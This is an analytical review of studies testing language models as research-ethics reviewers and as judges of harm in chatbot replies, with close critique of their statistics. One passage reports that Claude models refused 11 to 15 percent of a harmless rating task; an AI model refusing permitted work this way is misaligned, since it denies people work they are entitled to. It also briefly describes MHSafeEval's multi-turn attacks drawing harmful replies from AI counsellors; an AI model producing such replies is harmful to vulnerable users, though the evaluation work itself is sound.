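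The overlap scores prove little, because a reviewer could score almost as well as the models without reading the proposal. Suppose the reviewer just copied out the seven categories. Five of them (consent, privacy, vulnerability, validity and selection) would match issues on the professor's list, and three (privacy, vulnerability and validity) would match issues on the trials ethicist's. If the people sorting the issues accepted bare headings, the copied list would score 0.42 against the professor and 0.33 against the trials ethicist, both higher than the 0.25 between the two ethicists. It would be level with the models against the trials ethicist and only a little behind them against the professor.

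The real reports were better than a copied list. Hey and colleagues found them credible and coherent, and the instructions required an explanation, an assessment and a recommendation for each issue. Counting issues as present or absent doesn't measure any of this, so a vague paragraph under the right heading scores the same as a thorough one.

Some evidence suggests that the models did more than follow the list. Nine of the ten reports omitted conflicts of interest, as both ethicists did, and Claude never raised the selection of subjects. Eight reports mentioned harm to the community without an obvious cue. The listed categories are also standard topics in research ethics, so the models might well have raised most of them unprompted. Running the same proposal with and without the list would show which issues depended on it, but Hey and colleagues used a single version.

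The ethicists received the same list as the models, which probably made their reviews more similar to each other and to the models'. Four of the trials ethicist's five issues fit the listed categories, compared with five of the professor's ten, so the professor's review is the harder and more useful comparison. The models reliably raised the professor's five listed issues, except that Claude did not mention selection. They raised the other five inconsistently.

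The instructions also differed in that only the models' version told them to note any key ethical area the proposal did not address and to recommend how to include it. That line could easily have encouraged the models to add stock items, though the experiment cannot show whether it did.

Earlier studies of clinical research gave the models even more help. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2024), four language models answered questions about seven validated case studies. The questions covered the criteria for choosing participants, the participants' vulnerability, the information they should get in the consent form, the balance of risks and benefits, and whether a placebo was justified. The last question directs the model to a possible problem that a reviewer reading the proposal would have to notice without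 that prompt.

The models answered every question, and their answers were mostly similar. With a single prompt, they did poorly in some cases on whether the placebo arm was suitable, what the risks to participants were and how to reduce them. Using several prompts improved the answers on all three. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, recommend breaking the task into smaller steps or combining several very specific prompts. This is sensible advice for someone who knows what to ask, but if that person writes follow-up prompts after spotting a gap in the previous answer, part of the improvement is due to them.

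The same four models also wrote consent forms for the seven cases. The forms contained all the basic elements, so they could pass a check of their headings. But Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan found that they used jargon, understated benefits and failed to state potential risks, which participants need to know.

The same two researchers also tested three AI platforms on ten case studies of an IRB's work. *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*, a summary in the American Dental Association's ADA News, reports that the platforms effectively identified conflicts of interest, vulnerable populations, breaches of good practice and gaps in standard procedures. They also gave guidance on when a study qualifies for expedited review. The investigators compared the answers with practice guidelines, so the study mostly tested rule checking. Both studies date from 2024 and are now mainly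 of historical interest.

Other researchers have deliberately tested models on narrower tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on the participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications. The models answered 32 standard questions based on the Health Research Authority's requirements, and two reviewers scored the answers blind. Claude was the most accurate and found more departures from the guidance. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could accurately and consistently extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese protocols and consent forms.

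Much of the interest in model reviewers is in using them to raise issues. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports that proponents want models to flag errors and omissions, much as Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose. Critics worry about over-reliance, and about commercial IRBs that might put speed ahead of thoroughness. In Britain, the Animals in Science Committee's *Generative AI in animals in science* (2026), a letter to a government minister, lists possible uses in the review of animal research, from checking an application against a list of criteria to making a first analysis of its harms and benefits. The committee endorses none of them and advises reserving judgement. The evidence from human research supports using models to check applications against a list more than to search for harms without one, because in most of these tests somebody had already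 supplied the list.

### Conclusions as well as issues

Hey and colleagues told the models to assess particular aspects of the proposal without assuming that it was ethical or unethical overall, and they asked neither the models nor the ethicists for a verdict. The two ethicists found 12 issues in a study that the IRB approved as exempt, after its staff had made sure that precautions were in place. So a long list of issues doesn't imply that a committee would refuse the study, but an inexperienced researcher who receives eight issues from a model might reasonably think that the proposal is in serious trouble.

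*Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) did compare models' conclusions with experts', but in a different field, publishing ethics. Its cases came from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose members include thousands of journal editors. Editors bring anonymised disputes to COPE's forum, and other members advise them. The study gave all 12 suitable authorship cases from 2020 to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in late 2025. These disputes concern credit and the conduct of authors and editors more than harm to research participants, but the experts' advice on each case provides a standard for judging the models' answers.

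The two authors scored each answer from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Both models averaged 5 for advice that an editor could act on and nearly 5 for clarity. For identifying the ethical issues, Gemini averaged 3.91 and DeepSeek 3.82, and their scores for fidelity to the forum's view were similar. The models were therefore better at writing clear, practical advice than at identifying the issues in a case. This is a problem because an editor may not notice when clear advice has missed the main point.

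Agreement on conclusions looked high. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan recorded major disagreement with the COPE forum in 8% of Gemini's answers, and minor or major disagreement in 16% of DeepSeek's. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, but that measures agreement between the two human raters, not between the models and COPE. The raters designed the scoring system themselves and knew they were judging model output. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan acknowledge that the lack of blinding may have biased the scores.

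The models look worse in the individual cases. In one, a sole author admitted leaving out colleagues and wanted to retract the paper and resubmit it with a new author list. The forum advised against retraction for authorship reasons alone if the data were sound, and told the journal to clarify any copyright problems. With the shortest prompt, both models missed these points. In another case, two medical societies wanted to publish the same guideline in their own journals with the authors in different orders. The forum suggested naming the group collectively as the author. Neither model suggested this, and both favoured publication in a single journal.

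Some of the models' advice was risky. In one case, a journal had accepted a paper and then could not reach any of its authors. The forum recommended setting a deadline and withdrawing the paper if nobody replied, which the journal did. Gemini, with the shortest prompt, suggested that the journal might publish such a paper anyway if it dealt with an urgent public health problem. In another case, a co-author wanted his name removed from a published paper because an organisation had banned the lead author for misconduct unrelated to the research. The forum thought he should remain an author because he had done the work. Gemini with the shortest prompt and DeepSeek with longer ones proposed relisting him as a contributor, which Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan considered wrong. Both models still averaged 4.88 out of 5 for safety and avoiding invented claims.

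Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan attribute the missed legal points to training data, since contracts between authors and publishers are usually private. This explanation isn't very convincing. When an accepted paper's authors vanish, a model doesn't need to have read the contract to suggest checking whether they signed one. The advice against retracting papers over authorship alone isn't confined to private contracts either.

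The models also made suggestions that the forum had not, such as training editors to calm disputes and drawing up a code of conduct for authors. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan count these as added value, and some probably are. But when a statistician complained of being left off a paper, DeepSeek proposed a temporary editorial note on the article, which the two researchers called risky.

Gemini scored higher with more detailed prompts, but DeepSeek did not. The study used a minimal prompt, a longer one that added instructions and constraints, and a version of the longer one that also invited alternative approaches. Gemini's average for identifying issues rose from 3.55 with the minimal prompt to 4.09 with either of the others, while DeepSeek's fell slightly, from about 3.9 to 3.73 and 3.82. An average of 3.55 is possible with 11 whole-number scores but not with 12, so one case seems to be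 missing from the figures. With 11 cases, Gemini's improvement is six points in total, which two much better answers could account for.

The models' training data may also have included the experts' advice, because COPE publishes its cases together with the forum's advice, and these had been public for years before the test. Any memorized advice would raise the models' agreement with the experts, although the omissions suggest that the models did not just reproduce it. This is less of a concern for the Sephora proposal, because Hey and colleagues kept its text private and commissioned the two human reviews for the experiment.

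## Do models rate the seriousness of harms as experts do?

Models seem better at recognising a kind of harm than at grading it. In a study of mental-health crises, one model agreed well with the experts on the type of crisis in a message, but it was clearly less reliable than they were at scoring how well chatbots had replied.

Most of this evidence concerns AI systems, not research proposals. Before researchers use a model to judge thousands of chatbot replies, they compare its judgements with people's on a small sample. These people aren't always experts, and they often judge only whether a reply is harmful, not how serious the harm is.

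### Rules against encouraging attachment

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. They wrote a code of conduct for chatbots after holding listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists and talking with trust-and-safety staff at AI companies. Their benchmark uses nine of the code's requirements, each of which a rater can check from a single reply. For example, a chatbot should not claim to have a body, flatter the user or offer itself as a replacement for human company.

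Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, judged the replies of 26 chatbots. To check its verdicts, six members of the research group labelled 90 replies, with two people reading each one. The model agreed with the annotators on 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), while the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

The gap of 0.05 is too small to mean much, because with 90 replies the human kappa alone has a margin of error of about ±0.14. The comparison also favours the model. The annotators worked with the people who wrote the rules, and Huang and colleagues revised the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading. So the result is good evidence that a model can apply rules its users have tuned to it, but much weaker evidence that the model would agree with the psychologists whose concerns shaped the code.

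A second check used 180 new replies, 20 for each requirement, and compared three models with six annotators. The table gives kappa for all nine requirements together and for five of them.

| What the reply might do wrong | Between annotators | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a personal life | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Imitate human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
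| Defer to the user | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Flatter the user | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Use hooks to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| All nine requirements | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

With only 20 replies per requirement, small differences within a row mean little. The result for flattery is harder to dismiss, because the two annotators agreed with each other on 90% of these replies, while all three models agreed with them on only 65% to 70%. To recognise flattery, a rater has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved, which is a question of degree. All three models did well on claims to have a body or a childhood, which are explicit in the text.

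GPT-5.4 scored low partly because it is a stricter judge. Across the benchmark, it flagged 79.3% of replies for hooks that prolong the conversation, while Claude flagged 49.3%. The three judges still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. But Claude Opus 5.5 broke 28.5% of the rules it was checked against according to Claude Opus 4.6, and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4, so it would pass a regulator's 35% limit under the first judge and fail under the second. Huang and colleagues think judges' bias towards their own company's models explains at most a few percentage points of such gaps.

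### When nearly every case is harmful

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) shows that almost the same percent agreement can come with a much lower kappa. In its tests, a model plays a counselling client and tries to draw harmful responses from an AI counsellor over up to ten turns. GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model that newer ones have long overtaken, then rates the severity of the harm from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 or more counts as harmful.

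Two domain experts judged 100 of these dialogues without seeing the model's ratings. They said only whether each dialogue was harmful, and the comparison excludes any they marked as neutral. In the last row of the table, a dialogue counts as harmful only if both experts said it was. The counts of harmful dialogues are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, because the paper does not report them.

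| Compared with | Dialogues | Harmful according to the experts | Agreement with the model | Kappa | Agreement if a rater calls everything harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 91 | 82 | 86.8% | 0.33 | 90.1% |
| Expert B | 90 | 67 | 80.0% | 0.39 | 74.4% |
| Both experts | 86 | 62 | 77.9% | 0.34 | 72.1% |

Lee and colleagues overstate these results when they describe them as strong alignment. Expert A called 90% of the dialogues harmful and the model called 88% harmful. Two raters who used the label that often would agree on about 80% of dialogues by chance, which leaves little room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures. Someone who called every dialogue harmful without reading any would have agreed with Expert A more often than the model did. In the first EUDAIMONIA check, the labels split roughly two to one, so nearly the same percent agreement produced a kappa of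 0.71.

The model flagged more than half of the dialogues that each expert considered harmless (five of nine for Expert A and 14 of 23 for Expert B). It caught 92% to 95% of those they considered harmful, as a screening tool should. But it flagged 80 of 91 dialogues in one comparison and 77 of 90 in the other, so it would save a human reviewer very little reading.

A low kappa doesn't prove that the model is worse than an expert either. Lee and colleagues do not report how well the two experts agreed with each other, but their figures imply an upper limit. Both experts gave a verdict on 86 dialogues, and they agreed that 62 of these were harmful. Given their separate totals, they can have agreed on at most 70 of the 86 (81%), which gives a kappa of about 0.41. The model's kappa of 0.33 to 0.39 may therefore be close to the kappa between the experts. Finding out would require a sample with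 many more harmless dialogues.

The low bar for harm probably contributes to the disagreement. A rating of 2, labelled "minimal concern", can apply to a counsellor who sympathises with a client whose colleagues exclude him but suggests that there may be other explanations. In an example rated 3, a counsellor asks a client who skips classes whether a would-be lawyer should behave like that. The annotators did not at first recognise this as blaming the client. Lee and colleagues conclude from such cases that trained clinicians can overlook subtle harms. They may be right, but the rating scale may instead treat ordinary, slightly clumsy counselling as harmful, and more agreement statistics wouldn't settle which explanation is correct.

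The experts gave only yes-or-no verdicts on the 100 dialogues, so we don't know whether they would have ranked the dialogues by severity as the model did. Lee and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rejudge 2,955 individual counsellor turns, and it agreed with GPT-4o mini about harmfulness on only 53% of them. Agreement ranged from 41% to 62% depending on which model played the counsellor.

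Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in how the counsellors behaved. This isn't convincing, because both judges read the same turns. Their main result, that the attacks drew out harm in 91% to almost 100% of cases, could be quite different with the other judge.

### Replies to people in crisis

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) asked experts to grade replies on a scale. They also tested whether models could sort users' messages into six crisis categories, such as self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and a "no crisis" category. Four experts, whose backgrounds included psychology, mental health care and personal experience of mental illness, sorted the same 206 messages.

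GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts more (average kappa 0.65) than the experts agreed with one another (0.55). This can happen if each expert's ratings are somewhat idiosyncratic and the model's ratings fall near the middle of the group, because the model will then tend to match each expert better than another expert does. The model's kappas with individual experts ranged from 0.54 to 0.78.

Most disagreements were about whether there was a crisis at all. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. This kind of disagreement was slightly less common between the model and an expert, at 42%. For risk-taking behaviour, it was more common between the model and an expert (52%) than between two experts (36%). This category may be difficult because a message about reckless driving, for example, doesn't necessarily mention distress.

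The model lost its advantage when it graded replies. Two experts scored chatbots' replies, about 190 judging by the percentages, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using written criteria for each kind of crisis. The experts were within one point of each other on 95.3% of replies, and GPT-4o mini was within one point of an expert on 84.2%. Gaps of two points or more were therefore over three times as common between the model and an expert as between the two experts. Averaging three models' scores made agreement with the experts slightly worse.

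Even 84.2% may overstate the model's agreement with the experts, because scoring within one point of them is easy if most replies are good. In the main evaluation, GPT-4o mini scored most replies above 3.6. If the experts gave similarly high scores, a rater who answered 4 every time would have been within one point of them on nearly every reply, including some bad ones.

The model rated 0.26% of GPT-5 nano's replies as harmful and 2.79% of Grok 4 Fast's, with the other chatbots in between. Because the model's scores are often off by two points, it cannot reliably separate chatbots whose rates differ by a fraction of a percentage point. Larger gaps are more credible. On messages about self-harm, for instance, the model gave the worst score to 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies and 1.2% of GPT-5 nano's.

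### The direction of the errors

A high score means that a reply is appropriate. GPT-4o mini's errors were fairly balanced, with scores higher than the experts' in 23.5% of cases and lower in 20.7%. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, scored replies higher than the experts did in 34.7% of cases and lower in 7.1%. Llama therefore usually erred by rating replies as safer than the experts thought they were, and if it were used for screening, it would let through replies that an expert would have stopped.

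Balanced errors are better for comparing chatbots because they partly cancel out in an average, but a person can still receive a harmful reply that the judge scored as acceptable.

The experts weren't equally strict either. One gave the higher score in 33.2% of cases and the lower score in 6.8%. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues say the first expert was more generous, but their other figures contradict this. The model scored below the first expert in 16.0% of cases and below the second in 25.4%, so the second expert must have scored above the first in at least 9.4% of cases, which is more than the 6.8% reported. They probably swapped the two experts in one of the comparisons. If so, the model was stricter than one expert and more lenient than the other, and correcting it to match either would move it further from the other.

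### Consistent answers and correct answers

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran each model three times on the 206 messages, so we can compare each model's consistency across runs with its agreement with the experts. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings.

| Model | Consistency across three runs | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|---|
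| GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.86 | 0.63 |

All three models agreed with themselves far more than with the experts. Llama 4 Scout was more consistent than GPT-5 nano but agreed less with the experts, so choosing between the two by consistency would have meant picking the worse match for the experts.

Running a model several times and taking the most common answer won't bring its ratings much closer to a panel's. Repetition removes random errors, and these models made few. When GPT-4o mini scored the same reply three times, the standard deviation of its scores averaged less than 0.05 points. If it misjudges a reply by two points, it will probably make the same error again.

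### Predicting disagreement among the public

Two or four experts are too few to show how widely opinions about a harm vary. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 members of the American public, recruited online, each rate the same 150 requests that a user might send to a chatbot. They rated the harmfulness of each request from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children).

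Li and colleagues wanted requests that people would disagree about, since most safety datasets consist of clear cases. They took 5,692 requests from an existing benchmark and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite each one in 11 versions, from entirely innocent to plainly harmful. For guns, the most innocent version is a question about background checks, and a middle version is a question about whether private sales are really untraceable.

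Other models then labelled the 62,612 versions with the harmful actions, effects and human values involved. Finally, a search algorithm picked 150 requests that covered a wide range of subjects but came mostly from the middle of the scale, with a target of 64% from levels 0.4 to 0.6.

The selection used no human ratings. Li and colleagues assumed that moderately harmful requests would divide people and checked this afterwards. The assumption mostly held, and people disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. The intended levels correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, so the rewriting model's scale of harm was related to the public's but far from identical.

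The content of a request predicted its rating much better than the identity of the rater did, and features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The lay raters gave higher ratings to requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and relatively low ratings to those involving psychological or social harm. This is a reason not to treat the public as a stand-in for experts, because the EUDAIMONIA rules came from psychologists who worried about emotional dependence, the sort of harm to which these raters tended to give low ratings.

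Differences between people were harder to predict. People who used social media more or had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Some traits mattered more for particular subjects. For instance, political affiliation slightly changed how heavily people weighed harm to children.

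Li and colleagues argue that 2.3% is still a real signal, because most of the variation is between requests, and traits cannot explain variation of that kind. They are right that disagreement isn't just noise. But a panel chosen to balance age, education and politics would leave most of the disagreement unexplained, as would a model told to answer as a person with given traits.

Models predicted a person's ratings more accurately when given examples of that person's own ratings. Li and colleagues used 100 requests as examples and tested predictions on the other 50. The errors below are the average distances between predicted and actual ratings on the 100-point scale.

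| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1, shown the average ratings of 100 requests | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1, shown one person's ratings of 100 requests | 19.6 |
| GPT-5, shown one person's ratings of 100 requests | 19.5 |
| WildGuard, a specialised safety model, yes-or-no labels | 40.3 |

Giving GPT-4.1 average ratings barely reduced its error, which suggests that it could already estimate the typical view fairly well and that most of the remaining error came from individuals differing from that view. Giving it one person's ratings reduced the error by about a quarter. WildGuard's yes-or-no labels did worse than random guessing because they place every request at one end of the scale, while many people choose the middle.

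An average error of 20 points still leaves a lot of disagreement unpredicted, and even a smaller error wouldn't guarantee that predictions vary as much as the real ratings. Suppose five people rate a request 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. A model that predicts 50 for everyone has an average error of 24. A model that predicts 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 halves the error to 12 and puts the people in the right order, but its predictions cover only half the real range, so the person who rated the request 90 appears only moderately concerned. Li and colleagues tested predictions of individual ratings but didn't test whether the predictions for all 100 people were as spread out as the real ratings.

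Claude Opus 4 also refused to predict 14.9% of ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.3%, although the task was only to estimate how harmful a person would find a request. A model is of little use for rating severity if it refuses to rate the most alarming cases.

### Simulated experts and forecasts of risk

A narrow spread is a greater problem in forecasting, where the range of expert opinion is part of the result. In December 2025, researchers compared human experts in cyber-risk modelling with simulated experts, language models told to answer as experts would. The simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' and did not rise steadily with task difficulty.

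The smaller variation could easily be mistaken for greater certainty. In the survey of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe had a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points. The average of ten such estimates has a standard error of 7.6 points. If the estimates of ten simulated experts had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would be 1.6, and their average would look almost five times as precise. But ten answers from one model are more like repeated runs than independent opinions, and adding more would not correct an error they all share.

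The uneven estimates are a different kind of fault. An AI system that can complete a harder hacking task should normally pose at least as much risk as one that can complete only an easier task, so estimates that fall as the tasks get harder are hard to defend, whatever the true level of risk. Testers can check for this fault without a human panel by asking the model about a series of cases that differ only in difficulty.

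## Which harms of AI systems do models miss?

Language models readily name harms that almost any AI system could cause, such as privacy breaches and biased results. They more often miss harms that depend on where and how people will use a particular system. This pattern recurs across studies, but the studies are small, and most used models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have replaced. There is much less evidence that models overlook deliberate wrongdoing by companies or harm to particular groups.

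### Deliberate wrongdoing

*GPT versus Humans* (Rousi, Mäkitalo and colleagues, 2024) compared the ethical concerns that people and models raised about robots that cooperate through language models. The human experts were 11 members of the research team, all with doctorates, in fields such as robotics, software engineering and cognitive science. Each of their two workshops had eight people, so the abstract's total of 16 participants includes five people twice.

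Both workshops considered a home with two robot vacuum cleaners of the same brand and a new robot arm from a different company. In the first, which lasted two days, each expert spent 30 minutes writing down possible problems before the group compared notes. The second took place online three months later and focused on robots with generative AI. It was organised around a grid from the first workshop, with parts of the technology, such as sensors and networking, on one axis and safety, security and society on the other.

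The experts distrusted the manufacturers. They imagined robots that would block a rival brand's robot, withhold information from it or give it false information. They also worried that companies might deliberately make their products incompatible or design them to become obsolete, and that robots might exchange messages the household couldn't understand. The first workshop produced 61 concerns, including 17 about communication and ten about cooperation.

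The third workshop had no human participants. Two teams of GPT-3.5 agents (copies of the model that take turns in a conversation) discussed the ethics of such systems and produced 103 ideas in total, and another agent chose the better team. The methods section describes two teams of three plus the judge, which matches the abstract's total of seven agents but not its mention of two teams of six.

Rousi and colleagues conclude that the experts focused more on deviance, data privacy, bias and corporate misconduct, while the agents emphasised concerns from existing AI ethics guidelines. Their results only partly support this. Privacy and bias were central themes for both teams of agents. In the first human workshop, only three of the 61 concerns were about data security and privacy, and bias was not among the 13 themes.

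The difference over corporate misconduct is more convincing. The agents discussed deliberate harm, including propaganda and attacks on the system, but none of their listed themes was about a manufacturer acting in bad faith.

Even so, the comparison was unfair to the agents. Their project description read only "build a team of large language model agents cooperating" and didn't mention a home, vacuum cleaners or competing brands. An expert given that line probably wouldn't have thought of robots sabotaging a rival's product either. Rousi and colleagues kept the description general because whenever one team had a narrower description, the judge preferred the other team.

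### Harms in the news

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) judged models against news coverage instead of an expert panel. They collected 91,930 English-language articles about AI published by outlets in 30 countries between January 2020 and June 2023. GPT-3.5 extracted the harms mentioned in the articles and separately described each technology, leaving out anything negative. The tested models then read 514 of these descriptions and named one harm for each.

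Allaham and Diakopoulos used GPT-4 and a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, with instructions only. They also trained GPT-3 and Mistral 7B on about 32,000 pairs of descriptions and harms from the news. The table gives the percentage of harms in each category. It omits the trained GPT-3, whose results were broadly similar to those of the trained Mistral.

| Category | News | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B, instructions only | Mistral 7B, trained on news |
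|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 41.8 |
| Privacy | 16.5 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 9.9 |
| Economic impacts | 9.9 | 24.5 | 33.5 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 7.2 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| AI governance | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Miscellaneous | 6.4 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Physical and digital harms | 5.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Security | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| AI-generated content | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
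| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

GPT-4 named economic harms, mainly job losses, more than twice as often as the news did, and societal harms much less often than the news did. The societal category includes disinformation, blackmail and fraud, so GPT-4 may have overlooked deliberate misuse by outsiders. But the category also includes bias, and the published figures don't separate bias from misuse. Of these studies, then, only the robot study suggests that models overlook wrongdoing by companies.

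GPT-4's output hardly ever included governance, a category for complaints such as missing regulation or accountability. This may not be a fault, because weak regulation isn't really a harm that a particular technology causes. The output also never included the problem of detecting AI-generated content or the safety of autonomous vehicles and drones, but these two categories together make up only 16 of the 514 harms from the news.

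### Details of a particular system

The clearest evidence that models miss context comes from *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025). The study tested whether a model could write ethical requirements, the rules developers should follow, for two AI applications, one that detects fake reviews written in Arabic and one that translates Saudi Sign Language into text.

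For comparison, they interviewed one researcher about each application for 30 to 35 minutes, using a set of cards with questions about transparency, data and fairness. One had worked on the review detector for a year, and the other on the sign-language app for three years. Each standard of comparison therefore comes from one developer, not a panel of ethicists.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, then wrote requirements both by answering a single prompt and by playing four agents. One agent drafted requirements, a second checked their wording, an "ethics advocate" criticised them, and a fourth wrote the final list. The table shows how many of the human requirements each method recovered.

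| Application | Requirements from the interview | Recovered with a single prompt | Recovered by four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-review detector | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Sign-language app | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Both | 21 | 14 | 14 |

Both methods therefore had a recall of 67%. Yamani and colleagues report 81% for the agents and 75% for the single prompt in their conclusion. Their counts give those percentages only if every generated requirement that matches the interview is counted separately, so three versions of one requirement count as three successes.

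Both methods missed the same five requirements. One was that the review detector should ignore expressions whose meaning differs between Arabic dialects. Gemini repeatedly generated requirements for fairness across dialects, but none covered this specific failure. Another was that the sign-language app should log every mistranslation. The developers probably knew about these problems from working on the systems.

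Most of the model reports in the experiment by Hey and colleagues similarly overlooked the video platforms' terms of service. In both studies, the models covered the general topic but missed a fact about the setting.

Some of the missed requirements are not ethically important. One was that the app should respond within five seconds 95% of the time, which most people would call an engineering target. Another was that the developers should document their decisions about resources and video length.

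### What the document leaves unsaid

Both methods also missed a fifth, more serious requirement, that everyone who took part in collecting data for the sign-language app should sign a consent form. An app's description usually covers what the app does for its users, so a reviewer has to think of the people in the training videos. The agents also missed the requirement that the app tell users it would send their videos to the cloud for processing, although the single prompt produced it.

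The models that Hey and colleagues tested also never raised the question of whether the proposed study involved human subjects. But models do identify some of what a document leaves out. In both studies, they recommended standard safeguards that the human experts hadn't mentioned. They seem worse at identifying a missing group of people or an unstated assumption.

### Groups and regions

The evidence on neglected groups is weaker. With a single prompt, Gemini once produced a requirement that the sign-language app's training videos include women wearing hijabs and niqabs. The requirement did not appear consistently when Yamani and colleagues repeated the prompt, and the four agents did not produce it either. Facial expression carries meaning in sign languages, so an app trained only on uncovered faces could easily fail for women who wear a niqab. A test with only one run could have found either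 that the model detects this harm or that it misses it.

People can also overlook affected groups. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) describe a tool that matches a new AI product with relevant recorded incidents. They explored matching features with GPT-4o and then settled on eight, such as the type of technology and the intended users. They added 13 more, including vulnerable groups and legal jurisdiction, after 21 people with AI experience tried the tool. The original eight covered a product's users but not other people it might harm. The participants were mostly graduate students and researchers, so they can't speak for the other people a product might harm.

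News stories and incident records are poor tests for this kind of omission because they have similar gaps. American and Indian outlets published 64% of the articles that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) later studied coverage in 27 countries, again only in English. They found that the prominence of different risks varied by region and by the outlets' political leaning, so comparing a model with a different set of outlets would produce a different list of omissions.

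Incident databases mostly record sudden events. The definition used by AIAAIC, a large public collection, requires a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public (quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, 2025). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce such an event. The study's sources are mainly in English, and none of the incidents includes a child's own account. A model that never mentioned children's dependence on chatbots could therefore agree very well with the records.

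Social media provides more direct accounts of harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws its list of AI harms from Reddit comments, but Reddit users tend to be younger, male, American and highly educated, so the list probably underrepresents harms to older adults, women and people who don't speak English.

*LITMUS* (2026) presents a system that searches the scientific literature for evidence that a particular use of a language model carries a particular risk. Its results agreed closely with the AI Incident Database and another public collection, and with experts who checked a random sample. But the system had difficulty with risks that researchers had rarely documented. If harms to a group or region have attracted little research, a tool like this could easily miss them.

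Models could plausibly neglect some groups and regions, but none of these studies establishes that they do so consistently. Testing this would require a standard that includes the people missing from the records.

### Training text, prompts and length

Models may omit these harms because they repeat whatever is common in their training text. The news experiment supports this explanation. About 27% of the harms from the Mistral model without news training would have to move to another category to match the distribution of harms in the news exactly, compared with about 10% for the version trained on news. The two versions also received different prompts, so training may not account for the whole improvement.

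Training on news introduced gaps of its own. Privacy and security came up less often in the trained Mistral's output than in the news. In *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) also looked for alienation and loss of agency, two harms identified in academic research. Neither appeared in the news data at the level of detail they studied, and the trained models didn't produce them. Training made the models better at imitating news coverage, which is useful only if the coverage includes the harms that matter.

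Prompt wording is probably the main reason that the agents in the robot study never mentioned rival manufacturers. It probably also mattered in the experiment by Hey and colleagues, where the models raised the issues listed in the instructions far more often than others. But naming a topic isn't always enough. Gemini's instructions listed reliability, documentation, traceability and privacy, yet the four requirements for the sign-language app that both methods missed fall under those headings. For example, Gemini didn't raise the privacy of the people in the training videos.

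Length limits explain some of the gaps in the news experiment, where each answer contained one harm and GPT-4 was limited to 25 tokens, or roughly 20 words. Suppose a model ranks job losses as the most likely harm of every chatbot, followed by privacy breaches and then fake content. If it names one harm per chatbot, it will always name job losses and never fake content, even though fake content ranks third. This could easily be why GPT-4 missed some categories.

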